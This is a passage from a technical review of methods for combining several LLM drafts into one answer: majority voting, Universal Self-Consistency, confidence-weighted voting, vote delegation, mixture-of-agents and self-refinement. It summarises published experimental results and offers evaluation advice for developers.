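The parser is simple, but it can change the result of a vote. Unless it standardises the format, it counts "$12", "12 dollars" and "twelve" as three different answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested voting on 100 GSM8K problems with four recent models. GPT-5.2 scored 78% with one draft, 90% with five and 86% with twenty, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% with one draft to 74.3% with either five or twenty. Only GPT-5.2's rise to 90% was statistically significant. The single-draft scores are suspiciously low, since a Google model from 2023 scored 85.7% on the same benchmark. Mehta limited replies to 1,024 tokens and,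 when no expected pattern matched, took the last number in the reply as the answer. Some of the apparent reasoning errors may therefore be extraction errors.

### Asking the model to choose

For answers that a parser can't compare, such as summaries, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) proposed Universal Self-Consistency (USC) in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. The software puts the question and all the drafts, numbered from 0, into one prompt that ends with the instruction "Evaluate these responses. Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." The model replies with the number of a draft, and the software returns that draft.

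One of their examples is a question whose answer is a list of names, where no two drafts give the same list. An invented case shows how a model can still find a consensus. Suppose the question is which planets in the solar system have rings, and four drafts answer as follows:

| Draft | Planets listed | How often each appears in the four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, Mars | 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 |
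| 1 | Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Venus | 3 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 11 |
| 2 | Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune | 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 13 |
| 3 | Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune, Mercury | 3 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 11 |

A majority vote on whole lists ends in a four-way tie. Draft 2 has the most support from the other drafts and is the correct list. USC relies on the model to notice the overlap between drafts, without calculating each draft's total support.

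Chen, Aksitov and colleagues tested the method with eight drafts on two models that are now obsolete, Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. BIRD-SQL tests database queries, ARCADE tests Python code for data analysis, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For the two coding benchmarks, the vote is on the programs' outputs. The last column shows the score of a hypothetical selector that always picks the best of the eight drafts.

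| Benchmark and model | Greedy decoding | Random draft | Vote | USC | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| BIRD-SQL, gpt-3.5-turbo | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE, gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.0 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness), PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 | 93.8 |

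USC almost matched majority voting wherever a vote was possible, including on code, where it didn't need to run any programs. On TruthfulQA it gained more than five points over greedy decoding. On summaries it gained about one point, measured by overlap with a human-written summary. Asking for the most detailed draft instead of the most consistent one added another one to two points, so the draft closest to the others isn't necessarily the best summary.

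### How well the model finds the majority

More drafts make a majority vote more reliable, but they also make the USC prompt longer. When Chen, Aksitov and colleagues increased the number of drafts from eight to sixteen, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and USC picked the same draft as the vote less often. More drafts continued to help on TruthfulQA and BIRD-SQL. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because models handle long prompts less well and count imperfectly. Some of the disagreements with the vote were harmless, because two answers had tied for first place and USC picked the other one.

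A later comparison is less favourable. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) gave three open models ten drafts per question. The accuracy figures below are averages over six short-answer benchmarks. The right-hand columns show how often the selected draft gave the most common answer on MATH.

| Model | One draft | Vote | USC | USC pick in majority | Random pick in majority |
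|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 89.4% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 91.1% | 83.7% |

USC achieved less than half of majority voting's gain with the two 8-billion-parameter models and most of it with the 70-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B picked a draft with the majority answer 86.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the 83.7% expected from a random pick. USC also added 7% to 18% to the running time. Results on free-form answers were mixed. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose by 4.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.6 for Llama-3.3-70B but fell by half a point for Qwen3-8B, and the summaries USC picked were no better than single drafts.

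Oh and Lee were testing USC against their own method, so they had little incentive to tune USC. Their method adds six trained marker tokens to the end of each draft, reads the model's internal representation of those tokens, and picks the draft whose representation is most similar to the others. It returned the majority answer almost every time on GSM8K and added less than 1% to the running time. It requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't offer. An ordinary text-embedding model, which converts each draft into a vector, can replace the marker tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding model was nearly as good as the marker tokens for free-form answers but much worse for mathematics (43.9% on MATH, against 52.6%).

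The order of the drafts might also affect the choice. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues shuffled the drafts five times and found that PaLM 2-L's accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on TruthfulQA. Other work on models as judges has found large order effects. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between two texts, such as product descriptions, and saw each pair in both orders. The order decided 40% of the choices in the median run, and between 8% and 84% across all runs. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' choices shifted towards the top of the list as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were spread evenly, and that smaller models favoured the top most strongly.

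These findings may be compatible, because judging which drafts agree may be easier than judging which is better. Average accuracy is also a poor test of whether order matters. If six of eight drafts give the same number, a model can switch among those six without changing its score. Harmful and helpful switches can also cancel out, as with changes of wording. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that in product recommendation, a model's consistency across orderings can diverge from the quality of its recommendations. So even when average accuracy is steady, a user might get a different answer if the drafts arrived in another order. A developer can check this by running the selection again with the drafts in reverse order and recording how often the final answer changes.

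### Errors that selection cannot fix

A selector can only return an answer that is among the drafts. PaLM 2-L's eight drafts included a right answer on 57.2% of the MATH problems, which is the highest score any selector could have reached. On about 20% of the problems, USC returned a wrong draft when a right one was available. The equivalent gap on TruthfulQA, 26 points, is probably inflated because the automatic judge there has an error rate of 5% to 10%, and the hypothetical best selector gets credit if the judge mistakenly accepts any of the eight drafts.

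Selection also can't combine the good parts of different drafts. Without draft 2 in the planet example, all three remaining lists contain an error. But each ringed planet appears in at least two of them and each wrong planet in only one, so a vote on individual planets would give the right answer.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, applied this idea to biographies written by Llama-2 models. USC over ten drafts barely changed the share of correct facts for the 7-billion-parameter model (53.5%, against 53.2% for a single draft) and slightly lowered it for the 70-billion-parameter model (61.6%, against 63.1%). Long drafts differ in so many details that none is clearly the most consistent. The researchers then had the model split each draft into facts and check each fact against every other draft. Picking the draft with the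 best-supported facts raised the share of correct facts to 58.2% for the smaller model and 66.5% for the larger one. Writing a new biography from the well-supported facts raised it to 67.7% and 73.1%. With about 17 facts per draft, checking them all takes roughly 1,500 short checks per biography.

An error that most drafts share is harder to deal with, because selection favours it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens by sampling 64 answers from each of two small models to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average rose because the gains, though rarer, were larger. Many of the losses were on questions that the model seldom got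 right anyway, where even a fall from 10% to zero counts as a loss. But the worst losses were 47 and 46 points, so on some questions a single draft would have been much more likely to be right.

Agreement among the drafts didn't show where this would happen. On the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, and Llama did better on the questions with the least agreement. Agreement was still useful for reducing the number of samples. A system that drew eight samples, stopped if at least three-quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 was almost exactly as accurate as one that always used 64, with only 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama.

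*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found the same weakness in automatic error detectors. They were good at catching errors that varied from sample to sample. But among detectors that need no training, the one that did best on those errors did no better than guessing on errors the model repeated. Detectors trained on the model's internal activations did better on repeated errors, but still much worse than on varying ones.

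### Weighting the votes

If some drafts are more trustworthy than others, a vote should perhaps give them more weight. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, developed a method in which the model rates each of its own drafts after writing it. The software converts the ratings cᵢ into weights that sum to one,

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T),

and returns the answer with the largest total weight. The setting T controls how much the ratings count. A very high T gives every draft the same weight, as in a plain vote, while a very low one lets the single highest-rated draft decide. Suppose three drafts answer 12 with weights of 0.14 each and two answer 10 with weights of 0.29 each. A plain vote returns 12, but the weighted vote returns 10, by 0.58 to 0.42.

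The best rating across nine open models and four benchmarks was P(True), the probability a model gives to 1 when asked to mark its answer 0 or 1 for correctness. With ten drafts, using this rating improved accuracy over a plain vote by only about 1% in relative terms. The saving in computation was larger, because a plain vote needed 18.6 drafts on average to reach the same accuracy.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Right draft rated higher | Drafts saved, budget of ten |
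|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the draft's text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers rated 80% are right 80% of the time. A model can achieve this by rating every answer to an easy question 95% and every answer to a hard question 5%, but such ratings don't help choose between two answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore took pairs of one right and one wrong draft for the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher score. The four scores ranked in the same order on this measure as they did on savings. Even the best score was wrong on more than a third of the pairs, where guessing would be wrong on half.

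On harder questions, a model's confidence can stop indicating which answer is right. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred the option letter it chose to the next best letter. Even when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next. Right answers had somewhat larger margins than wrong ones across the whole benchmark, but not among answers to the same question, which are the ones a weighted vote compares.

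Other weighting schemes have produced modest improvements. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that weighting votes by a stated score from 0 to 10 beat a plain vote on eight classification tasks for OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano model, but it recommends checking this on the intended task first. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) weighted drafts using external omnimodal embeddings (vectors that can represent other media as well as text) and found small gains, though most of the performance came from the plain vote. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), each draft ranks several possible answers, and the system combines the rankings using election methods such as instant-runoff voting.

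In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) let uncertain voters delegate part of their vote. They sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into sixteen groups of eight, which serve as the voters. Each group votes for its most common answer. It keeps a share α of its vote, which is larger the more its eight samples agree, and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar. Those groups do the same with what they receive, until every vote is assigned to an answer.

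If k groups back the leading answer and m back its rival, with n = k + m, a simplified version of the process overturns the majority when

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m.

Here A is the majority, B is the minority, r = (1 − α)/α is the ratio of votes passed on to votes kept, and λ is the share of the passed votes that goes to the other side. In one philosophy question, ten groups backed a wrong answer for largely unrelated reasons, while six backed the right one with very similar reasoning. The minority won because the left side was 5.4, which exceeded the margin of 4. A majority of twelve to four is safe if its groups keep at least two-thirds of their votes on average.

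Of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, delegation answered 42.2% correctly and majority voting 40.7%. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of delegation. Sakai and colleagues took the majority vote over the sixteen group choices, so a group that split five to three counted as much as a unanimous one, and they scored every tie as a failure. A direct vote over all 128 samples would have been a stronger baseline. They tested only one very small model, at a high temperature of 1.5.

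Delegation also fails when the wrong answer has the more consistent supporters. On one engineering question, seven groups backed the right answer and seven backed a wrong one. The wrong answer won because the groups backing it had more internal agreement. Reversing the weights corrected the result on that question, but in a trial on 100 questions, two rules for deciding when to reverse them did no better than never reversing them.

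P(True), the best score in the earlier study, did slightly worse than chance here at separating right answers from wrong ones. The quarter of groups with the highest P(True) were right 32.1% of the time, against 35.4% for all groups. The small model and high temperature may explain this. Sakai and colleagues also pooled all questions, so their result doesn't show how well P(True) separates answers to the same question.

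### When to use each method

A plain vote is better whenever software can extract and compare the answers, as with numbers, labels, multiple-choice options and programs that are safe to run. The count is exact, works with any number of drafts and shows how large the majority was. USC suits free-form answers whose main content can be compared, such as short explanations, lists and code that the system can't run. Eight drafts is a reasonable starting point for USC, but a small model may choose little better than at random. For long factual texts, the biography results favour checking individual facts. Confidence weights mainly reduce the number of samples needed. Before using them, a developer should test on questions with known answers whether right drafts get higher scores than wrong drafts for the same question.

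Several problems are visible in ordinary logs:

| What to log | Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with no extractable answer | The share is high, or rises after a model update | The parser no longer fits the output format |
| Size of the winning vote | Ties and narrow wins are common | Too few drafts, or questions the model can't answer |
| Position of the draft USC picks, after random shuffling | Early positions win more often | Position bias |
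| USC's choice with the drafts reversed | The final answer often changes | Position bias, or no real consensus |
| USC's choice on questions where a vote is also possible | It matches the majority little more often than a random draft would | The aggregator can't count this many drafts |

A developer can't use these logs to find an error that nearly all the drafts share, because such a question looks like an easy one. Finding these errors takes a sample of questions with known answers, including some on which the drafts were unanimous. The developer can also use this sample to count how many right single answers the vote overturned and how many wrong ones it corrected. With twenty drafts, Mehta counted 18 corrected and 10 overturned for GPT-5.2, and 14 corrected and 18 overturned for Claude Opus 4.5. These counts compare the vote with only one draft per question, so some of the overturned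 answers may have been right by luck. Averaging over several single drafts gives a fairer estimate of how many users the vote would harm.

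## Writing a new answer from the drafts: mixture-of-agents and its variants

An aggregator can write its own answer instead of selecting a draft. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*.

### How mixture-of-agents works

Mixture-of-agents arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer answer the user's question independently. Each model in the second layer reads the question and all the first layer's drafts, then writes a new draft. Further layers repeat this until a single aggregator writes the answer the user sees. A model can appear in several layers, or several times in one layer.

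Let Aᵢⱼ be model j in layer i, n the number of models per layer and x₁ the user's question. The output of layer i is then

yᵢ = ⊕ [Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁, with j running from 1 to n, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input text for the models in layer i, ⊕ places their drafts in an aggregation prompt, and + joins two texts. Every layer gets the original question, but only the previous layer's drafts. A detail from the first layer, right or wrong, reaches the third only if a model in the second repeats it.

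The aggregation prompt presents the drafts as a numbered list and instructs the model to synthesize them into a single high-quality response, refining the drafts instead of copying them. It includes a warning that some of the information may be biased or incorrect. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to identify which drafts it relied on, so the final answer doesn't show where each statement came from.

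With l layers, the system makes n(l − 1) + 1 model calls, because the last layer needs only one model. Three models in three layers make seven calls: three for the first drafts, three for the second drafts and one for the final answer. If every answer is 500 tokens, the models write 3,500 tokens and read 6,000 tokens of drafts, since each of the last four calls includes three drafts. Calls within a layer can run in parallel, but the layers must run in sequence, so the user sees nothing until the last layer begins. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this delay and suggest using fewer layers, because the first round of aggregation brings the largest gain.

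They tested six open models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the final aggregator. The win rates below include the correction for answer length.

| System | Model calls | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat alone | 1 | 43.9 |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B alone | 1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 1 | 57.5 |
| Six models, two layers | 7 | 61.3 |
| Six models, three layers | 13 | 65.1 |

Qwen scored 17 points higher after reading one layer of drafts than with none, and another layer added about four points. So the drafts clearly helped the aggregator on average on these everyday requests. It is less certain that the full system beats the best proposer. Without the length correction, WizardLM alone scored 62.3 and the three-layer system scored 59.8. Two layers with WizardLM as the proposer scored 63.8, more than the mix of six proposers, which fits the later results for Self-MoA.

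### Writing an answer compared with ranking the drafts

To check whether the aggregator merely picks a good draft, Wang and colleagues had the same Qwen model choose one of the six drafts, and compared its choices with the answers it wrote itself. The written answers had a clearly higher win rate, though the paper plots the gap without giving a number. They conclude that the aggregator does more than select a draft.

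The comparison leaves other explanations open. The ranker had to reply with only a model's name, so it couldn't reason before choosing. The aggregator could work through the question as it wrote, which gave it another attempt at answering. A judge may also prefer an answer that gathers every point from the drafts, even if it is no more accurate. In a separate test, the method's answers were slightly wordier than those of its aggregator alone.

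Wang and colleagues also measured how many short word sequences the final answer shared with each draft, and found that it tended to share more with the drafts the judge preferred. This may be because the aggregator copied from the best drafts, but a good answer written from scratch would also resemble good drafts more than bad ones.

In one example, a user wants to talk about "Smooth", "a song by Rob Thomas". The judge scored WizardLM's draft 0.99 out of 1, Qwen's own draft 0.35 and the other four 0.00. The final answer combined details from three drafts: the collaboration with Carlos Santana from Llama's, the blend of rock, pop and Latin music from Qwen's, and the twelve weeks at the top of the charts from WizardLM's. It scored 0.99, the same as WizardLM's draft.

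### Merging many drafts from one model

Self-MoA uses the same prompt with several drafts from one model. When Li and colleagues had the best model for each task write six drafts and merge them itself, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.0% on general knowledge (MMLU) and from 49.5% to 52.6% on reasoning about code (CRUX). On competition mathematics, accuracy barely changed, from 69.6% to 69.8%, though that model could read only three drafts at once. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) also proposes having one model combine its own answers.

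The aggregator's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, limits how many drafts it can merge. For two Gemma 2 models the limit was four drafts. Li and colleagues therefore developed a sequential version, Self-MoA-Seq. The aggregator first merges one batch of drafts. It then merges the result with the next few drafts, and repeats this step until none remain. Each later prompt includes several copies of the latest merged answer, to bias the aggregator towards keeping it. If each call has room for six texts and three of them are copies after the first call, the first call merges six drafts and each later call adds three, so 24 drafts take seven calls.

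Li and colleagues found that the sequential version worked at least as well as merging all the drafts at once. The repetition should protect a good merged answer from a few bad drafts late in the sequence, but it could preserve an early mistake.

### Selecting, recombining or solving again

When an aggregator gives the right answer, it may have copied a right draft, combined steps from several flawed drafts, or solved the problem again without using the drafts. A right answer after four wrong drafts rules out selection, but it doesn't prove that the aggregator combined them. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, four drafts will all be wrong 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and a fifth attempt made without seeing them will still have a 40% chance of being right.

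*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) compares aggregation with a fresh solve, in which the same model answers the question again without seeing any drafts. Both used the same sampling settings and output length limit. The experiment ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on 30 problems from each of two 2025 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT.

The model first wrote 24 solutions to each problem. Farmanfarmaian used the known answers to build 472 sets of four drafts with zero, one, or at least two right answers. The sets with no right answer numbered 220 and came from 55 problems. Each draft ended at its first answer, which also appeared in a header above it. The aggregation prompt included a warning that some drafts might be wrong, and instructions for the model to reuse correct reasoning, fix mistakes and work out the solution itself. In another condition,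 the model saw only the four final answers.

| Right drafts out of four | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Answers only | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 71.0% | 96.0% |

When every draft was wrong, the aggregator still found the right answer 15.5% of the time, but it would have done better without the drafts. When at least two drafts were right, they helped a great deal, but a simple vote scored higher and needed no extra model call. Aggregation had the highest score of the four methods only when exactly one draft was right. A perfect selector would score 100% in that case, while a vote almost always fails, because a lone right answer can win only if all four answers differ and it comes first in the sort order that breaks ties. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not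 always right*, train an aggregator to recover correct minority answers like these.

Farmanfarmaian compared aggregation with the fresh solve using a sign test, which counts how many problems favour each method and ignores ties. After correction for three comparisons, the p-values were 0.024 when no draft was right, 0.076 when one was and 0.013 when two or more were. Farmanfarmaian used a significance threshold of 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05 because the decision to add HMMT had depended on the AIME result. The 24-point gain with one right draft doesn't meet this threshold. The loss with no right draft narrowly does, but it rests on about 20 problems where the two methods differed, and Farmanfarmaian set the stricter threshold after collecting the data. The seven-point lead of voting over aggregation is also inconclusive (ten problems favoured voting and four aggregation, p = 0.18).

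A second run checked the scoring. The original program took the first answer it found in each reply, which might have been a draft's answer that the model was only discussing. When the program took the final answer instead, aggregation scored 15.9 points lower than a fresh solve when no draft was right and 24.2 points higher when two or more were. But when two or more drafts were right, the advantage of showing full solutions over showing only answers shrank from 16.1 points to 0.8. The model may therefore gain little from the drafts' reasoning when several are right, as expected if it mainly selects one of their answers.

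### Why wrong drafts do harm

The simplest explanation is that the model copies the wrong answers. When aggregation failed on a set with no right draft, its answer matched one of the drafts 85% of the time on AIME and 89% on HMMT. Some matches would occur without copying, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. For fresh solves, made without the drafts, the figures were 37% and 51%. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the answer stated for a draft with another wrong one, the model became 6.8 percentage points more likely to give the new answer. Hiding the stated answers didn't improve accuracy, though the same values often remained in the drafts' reasoning.

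A control with off-topic drafts suggests that copying relevant mistakes isn't the whole explanation. Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong drafts with solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 17.3% for the genuine wrong drafts and 29.1% for a fresh solve in the same run. The 16.4-point loss against the fresh solve is statistically clear (95% interval 9.1 to 24.1), but the 4.5-point difference between the off-topic and genuine drafts is not. Much of the harm may come from the long prompt, or from presenting the task as a review of existing solutions. Yet 104 of the 192 wrong answers in this control matched an answer from one of the off-topic solutions, so the model still tended to repeat answers in its prompt.

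When none of the drafts was right, the aggregator also wrote less, averaging 1,737 tokens compared with 8,310 when solving from scratch. Farmanfarmaian leaves open whether the shorter output explains the loss.

The model can recombine drafts when they contain what it needs. In a constructed task, the right answer was the sum of two values, each of which appeared in a different wrong draft. Aggregation was right 76.7% of the time, while the fresh solve and the answers-only condition always failed. The contest results don't show how often recombination happens on real problems. On problems the model had failed in all 24 attempts, aggregation and the fresh solve both scored zero on AIME, while on HMMT aggregation scored 10.0% and the fresh solve 6.7%. Aggregation's loss to the fresh solve was concentrated on problems the model could sometimes solve. With four wrong drafts, aggregation scored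 33.3% on those problems against 52.8% for the fresh solve on AIME, and 7.7% against 36.5% on HMMT.

Farmanfarmaian limits these conclusions to one small model, two mathematics contests, drafts cut off at their first answer, and a single pass by an aggregator with no special training. The model may also have seen some of the problems during training. A version of the same model trained for longer reasoning produced sets of entirely wrong drafts on only three problems, too few to show whether wrong drafts harm it too. When at least two drafts were right, this version scored 96.0% by aggregating them, 84.0% by solving the problem afresh, and 98.0% by voting.

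### How the mix of questions changes the result

In deployment, no one knows in advance how many of the drafts are right, so the system has to use one method for all questions or choose between methods using some other signal. The best single method depends on how often each case occurs. The table below applies Farmanfarmaian's rates to three invented mixes of questions. In the first mix, for example, aggregation scores 0.70 × 15.5 + 0.15 × 67.2 + 0.15 × 88.7, or about 34%.

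| Share with no / one / two or more right drafts | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 15% / 15% | 34% | 35% | 17% |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 55% | 44% | 42% |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 79% | 55% | 78% |

Aggregation clearly beats both voting and a fresh attempt on question mixes of intermediate difficulty, because voting fails on the hard questions and a fresh attempt ignores the correct drafts on the easy ones. On the hardest mix, four drafts and an aggregation call do no better than one fresh attempt. On the easiest, aggregation does as well as a vote over the same drafts.

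Even with accurate shares, these rates might not hold in ordinary use. Farmanfarmaian weighted every problem in a group equally, including problems the model usually solves. In practice, sets with no right draft come mostly from problems the model nearly always fails, where another attempt will usually fail too. The 27.7% for a fresh solve is therefore probably too high for ordinary use.

The results for cases where every draft was wrong matter most for the worst case across wordings, because a misleading phrasing will often produce four wrong drafts. An aggregator that reads them may do worse than another attempt at the same phrasing. Farmanfarmaian's experiment didn't include drafts from other wordings.

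### Aggregators that read the full reasoning

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Beyond Consensus*, using an aggregator that reads the complete reasoning behind each draft. They report that it can find the right answer even when all the drafts agree on a wrong one, and that its helpful changes consistently outweigh the harmful ones. They attribute this to correct intermediate steps in minority drafts, which a vote discards. Their system rewords the question to get varied reasoning from a single model, and it runs the aggregator even when the drafts are unanimous.

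The abstract of *Beyond Consensus* mentions no fresh-solve control. Without one, a corrected unanimous error isn't evidence of recombination, because a fresh attempt without the drafts could have corrected it too. But fresh attempts alone would be unlikely to produce more helpful changes than harmful ones. Suppose 90 of 100 unanimous answers are right, and a fresh attempt is right on 95% of those questions and on 20% of the other ten. It would correct two answers and spoil four or five. An aggregator that corrects more answers than it spoils must be better at keeping right answers, perhaps because it changes an answer only after finding a clear mistake. A fresh-solve control would help to show whether it finds the mistake by reading the drafts or by solving the question itself.

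Differences between the models may also explain part of the disagreement. Fadnavis and colleagues' system solved 91.1% of 90 AIME problems, whereas only 38% of the individual drafts from Farmanfarmaian's model were correct. A stronger model might be better at spotting errors in the drafts it reads.

Other tests of full-reasoning aggregators use a vote as the baseline. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that its method beat voting on eight of nine datasets, and takes this as evidence that the aggregator uses the drafts' reasoning. The result shows that the aggregator does more than count answers, but an aggregator that solves the problem afresh can also beat a vote when few drafts are right. In some of the paper's examples, the aggregator did new work by making an additional tool call to verify something.

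*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) applies synthesis to tasks that take a model many steps. With GLM-4.7-Flash as both proposer and aggregator, a single attempt was right 30.0% of the time on average. With eight attempts, voting was right 32.8% of the time and the paper's aggregator 47.9%. At least one of the eight attempts was right 56.1% of the time. One more ordinary attempt would average about 30%, so the aggregator evidently benefited from the earlier attempts. The paper also describes right answers built from attempts that were all wrong, but the model might have found those answers without the attempts.

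The benefit of using the drafts' reasoning can also be small. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combines the steps of several drafts in a graph and measures how many drafts support each step. With four drafts per question, it scored about the same as a majority vote (67.5% and 67.4%). With twelve, it scored one point higher (69.9% and 68.9%).

Repeated rounds may achieve more than a single pass does. Farmanfarmaian cites recursive self-aggregation, a method from Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) in which the same Qwen3-4B model repeatedly writes new solutions from groups of four in a pool of sixteen. After ten steps, it solved 73.2% of the AIME problems and 47.6% of the HMMT problems, compared with 68.3% and 35.0% for a vote with the same budget. In one example, the model combined correct steps from several imperfect drafts when adding up the divisors of 9! that end in 1 (1 + 21 + 81 = 103).

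Some apparent recombination is a scoring error. Farmanfarmaian also cites Qi and colleagues (2025), who examined cases where their trained aggregator, SSA, seemed to find a correct answer that was in none of the drafts. They attributed most of these cases to formatting problems that had kept the software from extracting a correct answer from a draft.

### Details that only one draft contains

A long answer may need a detail that only one draft contains. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such details survive when drafts are combined. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without web access. Grok 4.6 then organised the drafts' claims, conflicts and sources into notes and, in a second call, wrote the final answer from the question and those notes. A judge model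 checked each answer against a detailed list of criteria.

The two-call method's final answers met 51.1% of the desirable criteria that exactly one draft had met, compared with 43.7% when a single call merged the drafts directly. The notes may therefore help, but the final answers still missed about half of these criteria. The overall scores are inconclusive on whether the extra step helps. The two-call method scored 1.9 points higher than direct merging on all 100 questions, but 1.7 points lower on the 68 for which the returned model labels matched.

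A lost detail can matter more than its effect on an average score suggests. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini merged the outputs of three agents into a plan for a data system. One output specified a 97-day retention period for raw data and pseudonyms for personal information. The merged plan covered the technical design in detail but left out both requirements. In another example, the model dropped a rule about approved software sources even though one of its two inputs labelled it a critical security constraint.

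Synthesis can also hide disagreement. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes how a model that favours coherent text can use vague language to cover an unresolved conflict, implying an agreement that the inputs don't support. The paper proposes a gate that publishes the merged answer only if its sources are verifiable. Otherwise, the system returns a report of the conflicting positions and the missing evidence.

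### Baselines for a synthesis system

A developer can compare a synthesis system with simpler alternatives on the same questions, reusing the drafts where possible.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| One answer from the best single model | Whether the whole system is worth its extra calls |
| A fresh answer from the aggregator, without drafts | Whether reading the drafts helps |
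| A majority vote, or USC for free-form answers | Whether writing a new answer is better than choosing a draft |
| The aggregator with the drafts' final answers only | Whether the drafts' reasoning adds anything |
| The aggregator with off-topic drafts of the same length | How much harm comes from the longer prompt and the review task |
| A perfect selector, using known answers | How many right answers the drafts already contain |

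Whether a system looks successful can depend on the baseline. Wu and colleagues' five-call system beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.2 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 8.3, but it beat Claude Opus 5, another of its proposers, by only 0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.6. Gupta and Akash's *Compute-Aware Mixture-of-Agents* describes a system that determines for each question when to stop aggregating. With two 3-billion-parameter models, it solved 85.0% of the GSM8K problems, five points more than ordinary one-layer mixture-of-agents but the same as a vote over four samples.

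These comparisons should account for cost, and the developer should report accuracy separately for questions with no correct drafts, one correct draft, and several correct drafts. On the easiest of the invented mixes above, aggregation beats a fresh solve by 24 points overall but does 12 points worse for users whose drafts were all wrong.

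## Critique and revision of a draft

A model can also work on a single answer instead of comparing several drafts. Researchers use "self-refinement" to mean two different procedures of this kind. In one, a feedback loop, the model criticises its own draft and revises it. In the other, query rewriting, the model rephrases the user's question before drafting anything, then answers the new version.

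### The feedback loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced the best-known version of the loop. A single model does all the work under three different prompts:

1. The model writes a draft, y₀.
2. It writes feedback on the draft, f₀. Worked examples in the prompt show it how to point to a specific passage and propose a concrete change.
3. The software stops if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or if the loop has run four times.
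4. Otherwise the model revises the draft, and the loop returns to step 2.

The revision prompt contains the question x and all earlier drafts and feedback, so that

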